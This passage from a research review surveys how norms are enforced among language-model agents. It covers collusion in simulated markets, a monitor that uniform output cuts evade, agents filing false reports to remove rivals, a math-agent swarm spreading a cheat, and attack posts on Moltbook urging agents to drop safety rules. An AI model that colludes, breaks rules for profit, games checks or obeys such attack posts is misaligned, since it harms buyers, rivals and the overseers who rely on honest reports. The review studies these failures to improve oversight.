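The condition also implies that without a penalty, any firm with something to gain will break the rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this on twelve language models acting as purchasing assistants. A regulation in the prompt required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which cost 2,400 dollars more than the cheapest uncertified one. With no penalty mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added a fine of 2,400 dollars and described an audit as unlikely, so that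 breaking the rule paid on average, seven models complied less often, and Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Similarly, in a well-known study of daycare centres, parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A fine that fails the deterrence condition can therefore be worse than none, because it leads people and models to treat breaking the rule as something they can pay for.

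### Results in the simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other, for six pairings. They ran each pairing 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition, and scored every run for collusion from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe).

| | No regulation | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
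| Mean tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition made no reliable difference. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast firms improved under it, from 3.2 to 2.4, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms got worse, from 2.9 to 3.6.

The threat of fines did not prevent offences by itself. Over the 90 runs, the regulator issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no sanctions. Either the deterrence condition often failed, or many firms did not act on it until they had paid a fine.

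It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices advised firms every round to diversify across goods, while firms under the written prohibition got the same fixed text and no feedback. A condition with notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the notices from that of the fines. The tiers also measure how concentrated and specialised the firms are, which is what the regulator monitored and the notices advised firms to change. Profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines, so it does not show that buyers paid less.

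Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, adapted the governance graph to a different problem. Eighteen language-model agents bartered goods, and an agent could take what its partner offered without delivering anything in return. The best of the eight arrangements they compared was a neutral mediator that carried out trades for agents who chose to use it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, in which contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. A mediator can make cheating impossible, as the fish auction does, because it carries out both halves of a trade. Mediation would be harder to apply to the two firms, since a regulator that set their quantities would have to know the right ones.

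### What the detector can and cannot detect

The tiers depend on two measures. Specialisation is the coefficient of variation of a firm's output, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a firm that makes $a$ units of one good and $b$ of the other, this is $|a-b|/(a+b)$. Concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares for a good. The *excess* of each measure is its proportional increase over the competitive benchmark.

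In the runs that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, firms often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. For this split,

$$CV_{excess} = \frac{75/85}{20/73.3} - 1 \approx \frac{0.882}{0.273} - 1 \approx 2.2$$

$$HHI_{excess} = \frac{0.941^2 + 0.059^2}{0.636^2 + 0.364^2} - 1 \approx \frac{0.889}{0.537} - 1 \approx 0.66$$

A specialisation excess above 1.5 is enough for tier 4, so the split counts as severe collusion.

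The paper does not compare its tiers with prices, but its formulas make the comparison easy. In the table, both firms follow the same pattern, and the first number is always for the firm's cheaper good.

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit per firm | Specialisation excess | Concentration excess | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competition) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 2.2 | 0.66 | 4 |
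| 60 and 0 (most profitable) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 2.7 | 0.86 | 4 |
| 35 and 20 (25% cut) | 72.5 | 1,588 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 80/5 split gets the worst score, even though buyers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than under competition. The firms have divided the market but produce so much that they gain nothing from dividing it.

The last row is the more serious problem. Suppose that both firms cut their output of both goods by a quarter. The price rises by 9.2, each firm earns about 10% more, and consumer surplus falls to 56% of its competitive level, lower than in the GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues presented as textbook collusion. The detector finds nothing. If every quantity is multiplied by the same factor $k$, then

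$$\frac{|ka - kb|}{ka + kb} = \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

and the market shares do not change either, because they are also ratios.

The Oracle's two remaining signals offer little protection. One detects synchronised changes, so a sudden joint cut could trigger it, but firms could stay below its threshold by cutting output gradually. The other detects unusually similar outputs by comparing the two firms' quantities of the same good, and the ratio between those quantities also stays the same. The probability of a sanction is then close to zero, so no fine is large enough to satisfy $pS \geq \Delta\pi$. The written prohibition covered restricting output to raise prices, but none of the four signals measures this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

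Competition and a uniform cut are indistinguishable states in the sense of the first section. This is easier to fix than the missing person in the corridor because quantities and prices are already public, so the regulator needs a new measure but no new sensor. Using consumer surplus, which Lin and colleagues reported alongside concentration, the regulator could flag the uniform cut without flagging the 80/5 split.

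A regulator that measured harm to buyers still could not tell whether the firms were colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that a cartel exists only if its members punish anyone who cheats, which makes the cartel itself a norm that the firms enforce. They test for this by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price, and checking whether its rival responds more aggressively than it would without collusion. They trained one set of small language models against a rival that copied the model's last price, and another against a rival that undercut it. Both kinds could earn the same cartel-level profits when paired with copies of themselves, so prices and profits alone could not distinguish them. Only models trained against the undercutter punished price cuts, and not in every training run. The test requires copies of the firms' agents,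 which the owners of closed agents have little reason to provide.

### A written rule that worked

Written rules did far better in an August 2026 study from POLIS, a research programme on rules for multi-agent systems. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave a planning agent a restricted file and a task that needed a specialist. The agent needed authorisation to send the file outside its organisation. Using an outside specialist was worth 10 points without approval and 9 with it, while keeping the work inside was worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the episode. Although the workflow has three roles, one language model made all the decisions.

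Each of six arrangements ran for 384 episodes, spread over four models.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the recorded origin of the restriction | 0 | 95.6% |

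The guard that checked labels failed because ordinary work on a file could change its label without anyone lifting the restriction, and the guard could not distinguish such a file from one cleared for release. All 22 violations came from 96 episodes that the study had built to include this weakness, and 18 of the violations came from one model, DeepSeek V3.2. The other guard relied on a record that the agent's ordinary work could not alter, which listed the original restriction and any authorised change to it.

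The two arrangements with no violations were the detailed written rule and the guard that checked origins. No agent attempted a forbidden transfer under the written rule. With the guard, agents attempted forbidden transfers in 51 episodes. The guard blocked every attempt and let the agents try something else, and they completed the task safely in 44 of those episodes.

A guard can therefore protect against agents that would ignore a written rule. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this more drastically in a simulated settlement, where a central ledger checks every attempted action against the state of the world. They disabled parts of the inhabitants' decision-making, replaced all of it with a language model, and fed some inhabitants false information. The false information led to 5,455 invalid attempts, all of which the ledger refused. Marsden and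 colleagues did not test a capable agent looking for a way around the ledger, the case that matters most when strangers' agents can join.

### Why written rules failed in the market

The POLIS results do not show that text is better than code, because the arrangements differed in the information agents had as well as in how enforcement worked. As Abdullah X points out, agents under the detailed rule learned that ordinary changes to a file do not lift its restriction, while agents under the label-checking guard learned only that the guard checked the label.

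The two written rules also covered different kinds of behaviour. The POLIS rule concerns a single act, which the agent performs alone and can recognise beforehand. Market division is a pattern that two firms produce together over many rounds, and the prohibition did not specify how much specialisation was too much. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found a similar difference in a conversational agent, which followed rules with countable targets, such as a limit on reply length, much more closely than rules about its manner. When instructed not to be overly agreeable, it still validated the user in 51.7% of its turns.

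The market prohibition also instructed each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, which could conflict with its ban on specialisation. Suppose a firm's rival makes 80 units of the rival's cheaper good and 5 of the other. The firm's most profitable response, according to the formula, is to make 57.5 units of its own cheaper good and 10 of its more expensive one. Its specialisation excess is then about 1.6, which puts the market in tier 4, the score for severe collusion, even though the firm followed the instruction to compete independently.

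An agent that obeyed the POLIS rule by asking for approval also gave up only one point out of ten. The firms had nobody to ask, and each would have lost 356 a round by giving up a well-run cartel. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) gave agents a labour-cost target in an economy with a legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan. All eight models complied when the target allowed it, but five paid an illegal wage when the target dropped to 2,200. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models under pressure to meet performance targets often judged their own actions unethical afterwards, so ignorance of the rule does not fully explain such behaviour.

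Yet a vague rule can be effective even when sellers have a strong profit motive. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5-mini sellers set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. Patient sellers settled at prices 57% above the competitive level. When the researchers told the sellers to avoid collusion, without specifying how, prices ended up 29% below that level, close to the cost of production. The same model scored worse under the written prohibition in the Cournot market.

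The difference may lie partly in how the two studies measured success. A seller that sets prices can avoid collusion by charging less, which counts as an improvement on a price index. A firm that sets quantities can lower prices by producing more, but if it produces more of its cheaper good, as in the 80/5 split, its specialisation rises and its tier gets worse. Some of the firms that seemed to ignore the prohibition may therefore have been following part of it. Comparing prices under the three conditions would help settle this.

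Measurement cannot explain every failure of written rules, though. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew rules from an agent's past mistakes and supplied them either as text in the prompt or as code that blocked the forbidden action. In a simulated online shop, agents broke the rules in 40% of episodes without the extra rules, 39% with the text and 1% with the code. In a simulated science laboratory, the figures were 70%, 70% and 0%. The rules were concrete, such as selecting the thermometer before the object to be measured, so even a clear written rule about a single act does not guarantee compliance. The code supports only six kinds of rule, all about one agent's own actions, and none could express a ban on dividing a market.

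In an open system, the regulator also cannot control which model receives the rule. Across all their tests, Okamoto and colleagues found that compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another, and neither a model's benchmark scores nor its developers' description of how they trained it predicted its compliance. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have no incentive to put an anti-collusion instruction in their agents' prompts, and that a regulator could hardly verify that they had.

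## AI agents that report one another: enforcement by peers

The regulator in the simulated market relied on publicly visible quantities and prices, but many violations don't show up in such figures. A false claim in an advertisement, for example, can't be detected until somebody checks it, and in a large open system no central observer sees everything or has the resources to check it. The other agents already see much of each other's behaviour, so a designer can ask them to do the monitoring.

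Peers have interests of their own, however, so an agent may not check the others, or it may lie about them. Theorists in the 2010s worked mainly on how to reward checking, while experiments with language models in 2026 showed how much damage lying can do.

### Paying agents to check one another

In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) consider a website where agents post content and norms forbid, for example, copyrighted images and abusive comments. Checking posts takes effort, and the operator cannot pay for it out of fines because an agent that owes a fine can leave and rejoin under another name.

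The proposed solution is a currency of tokens that agents can spend only on posting, at one token per post. Agents earn tokens by checking other agents' posts before publication. They are rewarded only when they find a violation, so they gain nothing by pretending to have checked. The operator discards any post found to contain a violation.

In the inadvertent version of the problem, each post violates the norm with probability $b$, without its author knowing. The reward for finding a violation is $1/b$ tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. If one post in five violates the norm, finding a violation earns five tokens.

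The total number of tokens has to stay constant, because if there are too many, no agent needs to monitor, and if there are too few, agents often cannot afford to post. An agent that posts therefore gives its token to a randomly chosen agent, and when a monitor finds a violation, another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. Charging a bystander is fair here because the violations are accidental, so everyone pays the same amount on average.

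Each agent volunteers to monitor whenever it has fewer than $k$ tokens. If the agents are numerous and patient enough, some value of $k$ makes this an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. Some agent is then always willing to check, and no violation gets published. In simulations, the distribution of tokens was stable with as few as 1,000 agents. There is also an equilibrium in which no agent volunteers, so the operator has to announce the intended behaviour and hope that enough agents adopt it.

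Monitoring is worthwhile for the community as a whole only if violations do enough harm. Suppose that a published post is worth 1 to its author, a check costs $\alpha$, and each published violation costs the community $C$. A round is then worth $1 - bC$ on average without monitoring and $1 - b - \alpha$ with it, so monitoring is better when

$$C > \frac{b + \alpha}{b}$$

If one post in five is bad and each check uses up a tenth of the good a post does, checking is worthwhile only when a violation does at least one and a half times as much harm as a post does good.

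### Agents that break the norm on purpose

In the strategic version, agents choose between submitting a good post, worth 1, and a bad one, worth $\kappa > 1$ if it gets through. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is now impossible. If monitors caught every bad post, no agent would submit one. Monitors would then never earn a reward, so they would stop checking, and agents could submit bad posts safely.

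The designer can still make violations as rare as they like by checking only some posts. Suppose a good post earns 1 and an unchecked bad post earns 2. The operator asks for a monitor half the time, deciding only after the agent has submitted its post. A bad post then earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 1, the same as a good post. In general, if an unchecked bad post earns $\kappa$, the operator checks with probability $1 - 1/\kappa$.

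Agents are then indifferent between good and bad posts, so something has to hold the number of bad ones steady. The designer picks a tolerable rate $\beta^*$ and pays monitors $1/\beta^*$ tokens for each violation they find. If the observed rate $\beta$ drifts away from the target, the operator changes the probability of a check to

$$1 - \frac{\beta^*}{\beta\kappa}$$

With a target of 1% bad submissions and $\kappa = 2$, a rise to 2% increases the share of posts checked from 50% to 75%. A bad post is then worth only 0.5 on average, so agents go back to submitting good ones. At the target rate, half of the bad submissions escape a check, so about one published post in 200 violates the norm.

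The scheme depends on a steady supply of violations for monitors to find, so the target for violations can never be zero. Alechina and colleagues themselves describe this dependence as perverse. The scheme also covers only norms that forbid a single act, so it could not have helped with the two firms that divided a market over many rounds.

A false accusation earns nothing in this system, because a monitor has to supply evidence that anyone can check instantly. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody therefore has to monitor the monitors. It also shows that groups of agents cannot profit by colluding, and that the members can run the lotteries and keep the accounts without an operator. But the proof about collusion assumes that "the actions and agents are exactly those in our model",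 so it does not cover an agent that only wants to cause trouble. Members compare their records of how many tokens each agent has, and the system stops if any two records disagree, so one such agent could halt everything by lying about a balance. Known methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers would fix this particular weakness.

### Returning under a new name

An agent that can get a new identity for free can escape any punishment attached to its old one. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that a large degree of cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from members who already have a good reputation. The drawback is that honest newcomers get the same poor treatment as returning offenders.

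The token system follows this principle. A new agent starts with no tokens and cannot post until it has earned one by monitoring or received one by chance from a poster. If newcomers started with a few tokens, an agent could spend them, never monitor, and rejoin under a new name for more, which is called a Sybil attack. The system also never expels agents. A violator loses its post and the token it spent on it, and rejoining under a new name would recover neither.

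The fish auction in Blanes had a simpler solution, which was to admit only buyers with a contract and a line of credit. That works where an agent's owner is a known business, but it gives up some of the openness that the token system was meant to preserve.

### Violations that nobody can prove

A monitor cannot immediately prove that an encyclopedia article is unbalanced. Reasonable members may disagree, and a monitor might condemn an article only because it dislikes the opinions in it. For norms like balance, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues replace the single monitor with a randomly chosen committee that votes (*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, 2017).

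Since nobody can check whether a vote was right, the payments depend on whether a member votes with the majority. A member that votes against the majority pays a token to the author of the submission. A member that votes with a majority to reject the submission receives a reward from the author, and one that votes with a majority to accept it gets nothing. The amounts are set so that members lose tokens on average if they vote without looking at the submission, and gain them if they look and vote honestly.

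Committees can be very accurate if their members err independently. If each member is wrong 10% of the time, a committee of ten accepts a bad submission about 0.015% of the time. The operator can save effort by asking five members first and calling the other five only when fewer than four agree. This uses about 5.4 members per submission on average and raises the error rate to roughly 0.06%.

Honest voting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone always voting "acceptable". Alechina and colleagues expect members to vote honestly because most want the community's standards upheld. Worse, the payments discourage dissent when something unforeseen happens. Suppose nine members judge a submission by the usual standard and the tenth notices a danger the standard doesn't cover. The tenth pays a token for dissenting, and so has a reason to vote with the others next time.

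### Marketing posts, competing chatbots and a fishery

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) tests how language models use the power to report each other when a report requires a written reason but no proof. The agents compete in three simulated environments.

| Environment | Number of agents | What they do each round | Reward | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
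| Marketing | 16, 32 or 64 | post an advertisement for a product | votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | 16, 32 or 64 | answer the same request as a rival | 1 for winning a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | take up to 100 fish each from a shared lake | fish caught | a United Nations code for responsible fishing |

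The lake starts with 3,000 fish, and its growth formula allows a sustainable catch of at most 225 per round. Twenty agents that each took their individual maximum would leave 1,000 fish after one round and none after two.

Every agent's prompt contains the norms in plain language, such as a rule that advertisements must not misrepresent products. In each of the 15 rounds, an agent can report as many others as it likes. The only penalty is removal, after which an agent earns nothing. The remaining agents see who was removed, but not who reported them.

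Half of the agents in each run were meant to behave badly. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt created these agents by fine-tuning the model Qwen3-Next on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples concerned marketing, chatbots or fishing, but earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The good agents in these runs received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they instead used a prompt to tell the bad agents to win at all costs, hint that they could use enforcement to eliminate rivals, or directly instruct them to file reports for that purpose.

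### False reports against rivals

In the simplest arrangement, one report is enough to remove an agent. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones in all three environments. In marketing and chatbots they also filed many false reports, although nothing in their training or prompts had suggested it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was reporting a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators.

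In the fishery, by contrast, the same bad agents filed mostly accurate reports, and enforcement removed violators faster than it removed other agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives, because a marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that take too many fish. Agents prompted to win at all costs did not make this distinction, and their false reports emptied the fishery within three rounds.

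Besides using the report button, some bad agents sent private messages asking others to report a third agent, or threatened to report a competitor to gain leverage over it.

The instructions may have encouraged abuse, because each chatbot was told in a single sentence to think about its leaderboard standing and about whether its last opponent deserved a report. But good and bad agents got the same sentence, and only bad agents wrote openly about using reports to remove competitors. A report counted as false if the judging model had not flagged its target. That model missed about a fifth to a quarter of the violators that a stronger judge found, so some of the "false" reports were probably correct. The same pattern of abuse appeared when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

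### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms for deciding what a report should lead to:

- *Naive* removes every agent that anyone reports.
- *Checked* passes the report to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which looks at the accused agent's last three rounds of actions. Removal follows only if this verifier finds a clear violation.
- *Backfire* does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
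- *RepVote* gives every agent a reputation based on its past reports, and pays less attention to agents whose reports have often been wrong.
- *EscRepVote* is RepVote with a penalty that grows with each false report.

In RepVote, an agent with $v$ valid and $f$ false reports has the reputation

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}$$

so everyone starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, RepVote adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the case, the reporters' reputations change accordingly, and the score returns to zero. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check.

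An agent can exploit this rule by mixing true reports with false ones. The obvious countermeasure is to count each false report $k$ times. EscRepVote goes further and makes the $j$-th false report count $kj$ times:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

With $k = 3$, the first false report counts three times, the second six times and the third nine times. An agent might file equal numbers of valid and false reports.

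| Reports filed | RepVote | Fixed penalty, $k = 3$ | EscRepVote, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 valid, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 valid, 2 false | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 3 valid, 3 false | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

After three reports of each kind, RepVote gives $5/9$ (about 0.56) and EscRepVote gives $5/24$ (about 0.21). At 0.56, the agent's next report no longer triggers a check on its own, but a second report against the same target does. At 0.21, it takes four reports against the same target to trigger a check.

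The growing penalty matters most against a patient attacker that files true reports to build up credit. If the attacker files 300 reports and never lets its reputation fall below 2/3, then by Ye and Steinhardt's formulas it can file up to 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under EscRepVote.

Reputation determines only which reports the verifier checks. The verifier decides whether to remove the accused, so a false report succeeds only when the verifier makes a mistake. Under both reputation rules, an honest agent that mistakenly reports a rival loses influence but stays in the system.

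### Which mechanism worked best

The 12 settings combine three environments with four kinds of bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how many violators it removed for a given share of compliant agents removed by mistake. Random removal scores 1, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 | Times in top two |
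|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It won outright in only four, but it never did badly, which matters when a platform's operators don't know what kind of agents will join.

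Backfire was the most erratic mechanism. Against agents explicitly instructed to abuse reporting, it performed best in every environment, because those agents filed so many false reports that Backfire soon removed them. Against the fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than chance. Good agents sometimes made honest mistakes, and the small verifier sometimes rejected correct reports. In both cases, Backfire removed the agent that had tried to help.

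Small differences in the table may be noise, so the broad ranking is better supported than the exact penalty. EscRepVote's marketing score averaged 2.76 over eight runs, but 3.40 over four runs in a separate test with the same settings. In that test, a $k$ of 5 or 7 beat the default of 3 in three of nine settings, with no clear pattern.

### Reporting is also an action

Before the marketing platform had a report button, agents could only post and send messages. With the button, each of the 64 agents can also accuse any of the other 63, and the state of the system includes which agents are gone and how much each remaining agent's word counts. Even a complete model of the advertisements, users and votes would become incomplete as soon as enforcement began. All nine marketing norms concern advertisements, so a false report violates none of them. The enforcement mechanism had created a situation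 that the designer of the norms had not foreseen.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* recommends, in its abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, mechanisms that anticipate "becoming part of the environment they govern". Ye and Steinhardt did this by hand, observing how agents abused the first mechanism and then designing formulas that made the abuse less profitable. A norm against false reports would not have been enough, because agents would have enforced it by filing more reports.

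The comparison of mechanisms also depends on assumptions that an open system may not satisfy. The scores are calculated as if the judge recognised every violation, but the judge was GPT-5 mini, which agreed with the stronger judge on 81% to 89% of agents. The verifier that decides on removals is a much smaller model, and it reads the reporter's account of what happened. An agent that learned to write persuasive accusations could attack the verifier directly, a threat that Ye and Steinhardt leave for later work.

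The population is also fixed, except that agents can be removed. If agents could join or return, one whose reputation had fallen to 0.21 could reset it to 0.67, where a single report triggers a check, by registering again. A removed agent could come back the same way. Starting newcomers at a low reputation would close this gap, but it has the drawback that Friedman and Resnick identified, because the platform would then ignore honest newcomers too.

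Finally, the norms in the experiment already cover every kind of harm that it counts. When norms have gaps, peer reporting can reward the wrong reports and penalise those that could reveal the gaps, even if the agents report honestly and the verifier applies the norms correctly. Suppose the warehouse robots from the first section can report each other for breaking the rule "never stop in the corridor", and the verifier receives only their positions and speeds. Robot A stops for a fallen worker, and robot B reports it. The verifier confirms the violation, EscRepVote removes A, and B's reputation rises. Robot C then reports another robot for speeding past the worker. No norm forbids that, so the verifier rejects the report and C's reputation drops from 2/3 to 1/3. Backfire would remove C altogether.

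Agents sometimes notice such gaps. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with a swarm of mathematics agents that shared a knowledge library. Some agents found a way to cheat, the method spread through the library within 27 minutes, and the swarm "solved" its remaining 34 problems. About 9% of the agents exploited the flaw, another 5% hesitated before joining in, and 62% were unaware of it. The remaining 24% refused to cheat and took actions such as warning the others, filing bug reports and proposing patches.

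In Ye and Steinhardt's environments, every report has to name an offending agent, so an agent that discovered a fault in the norms themselves could not tell the platform about it. The environments have no equivalent of a bug report, which describes a flaw in the system so that whoever maintains it can make a repair.

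## Moltbook: a public network of AI agents

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents write the posts. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that agents set up a community there for reporting the site's bugs. It warns that some such stories are impossible to verify, because a person may have told the agent what to do. The same doubt applies to nearly everything researchers have measured on the site.

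Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) counted 175,036 agents and 2.19 million posts in the first 61 days, with half of the posts published by day 16. Meta bought the site in March for an undisclosed sum and hired its founders (Fortune, 2026). The site is still running. The October 2026 revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Moltbook itself counted 2.9 million registered agents in June, but owners had verified only about 207,000 of them.

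### Open in all three senses

Almost anyone can add an agent to Moltbook. Registration takes a single request to the site's server, after which a person confirms ownership by email and with a post on X (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). Most agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's computer. Agents can post, comment, vote, follow each other and found communities called submolts.

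The agents' internals are hidden too. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Other agents normally see only the resulting posts. The world is open because a post can contain any text, so nobody could list the possible situations in advance.

In its first months, Moltbook published its rules mainly as three text files. One explains what agents can do, and another sets limits, such as a maximum of three posts on an agent's first day. The third is a checklist that each agent downloads and works through about every 30 minutes. Moltbook can therefore give new instructions to thousands of other people's agents within an hour, although owners can override those instructions.

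*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that each community has an owner and moderators who enforce local norms. For the site as a whole, SecureMolt's *Moltbook* reports that Schlicht left spam removal and basic standards largely to his own AI assistant. A few days after the sale to Meta, new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today. Moltbook can therefore sanction agents' owners, who have something to lose, if it can find them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 71.1% of the X accounts linked to agents had a default picture and no biography.

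### Who wrote the posts

In one of Moltbook's most famous posts, an agent seemed to urge others to invent a language that humans could not read. People had staged the post by exploiting the site's weak security, as The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports. In the site's first week, an unsecured database let outsiders post as any agent, and Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours to fix the flaw.

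Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents' own activity from human prompting by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person intervenes at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean, and treated a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

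The test probably overstates human influence. It assumes a cycle of four hours or more, but Moltbook shortened the cycle to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days of data. An agent that posted every four hours for three days and then every half hour for five would score about 1.2 without any human intervention. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, but interpreted it as a sign of automated scripts because many actions were less than a second apart.

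Two other studies, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) and *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), examine how agents react to risky posts. The five studies treat human authorship very differently.

| Study | Posts | Comments | Treatment of human authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 | 5,712 | assumes that agents wrote everything |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 | 345,580 | analyses all posts together, but finds signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents |
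| Li | 226,938 | 447,043 | classifies agents by posting rhythm |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.31 million | 6.7 million | separates behaviour that changed with Moltbook's instructions from behaviour that did not |
| Ayan | 2.19 million | 11.2 million | concludes that nobody can tell from the data |

An agent that acts on a schedule may still be following its owner's norms. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the rules for one cautious agent on Moltbook. The rules forbid the agent to follow instructions embedded in other agents' posts, which makes it harder to mislead. They also require it to avoid controversial positions and provocative posts, and to do nothing when in doubt, so it would rarely warn anyone else.

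### How often agents objected

Manik and Wang classed 18.4% of posts as "action-inducing", meaning they contained language likely to prompt another agent to act. This figure does not measure harm, because a post counted if it contained a single cue such as "use", "run" or "should", so "you should never run unknown code" would qualify. Narrower definitions give lower figures. Zhang and colleagues used pattern matching and flagged 15,915 attacks, about one in thirty posts and comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier labelled 7.2% of a filtered sample of 2.5 million items as malicious, a category that includes scams and instructions for abuse.

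Manik and Wang found that action-inducing posts drew a higher share of warnings than other posts. They identified warnings by keywords too, so a comment that agreed with a post about risky software could count as an objection to it. Across all posts, endorsements were more common than warnings.

Zhang and colleagues examined replies to attacks, such as posts urging agents to break free of their safety guidelines. Only 7.5% of the replies were defensive, while 4.9% complied with the attack and 17.0% discussed it as philosophy. Attack posts averaged six times the score of other posts, which the paper interprets as the platform rewarding attacks. That comparison is weak because four posts account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The highest had 730,718 points, although the data set contained only 27,269 agents, and one widely read post described a flaw in the vote counting.

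Agents rarely used downvotes, their only formal means of disapproval. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforce community norms, which conflicts with Manik and Wang's conclusion. The findings differ partly because Manik and Wang count warnings in comments, which carry no penalty, while Zerhoudi and colleagues count downvotes, which at least lower a score.

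### Whether objections changed anything

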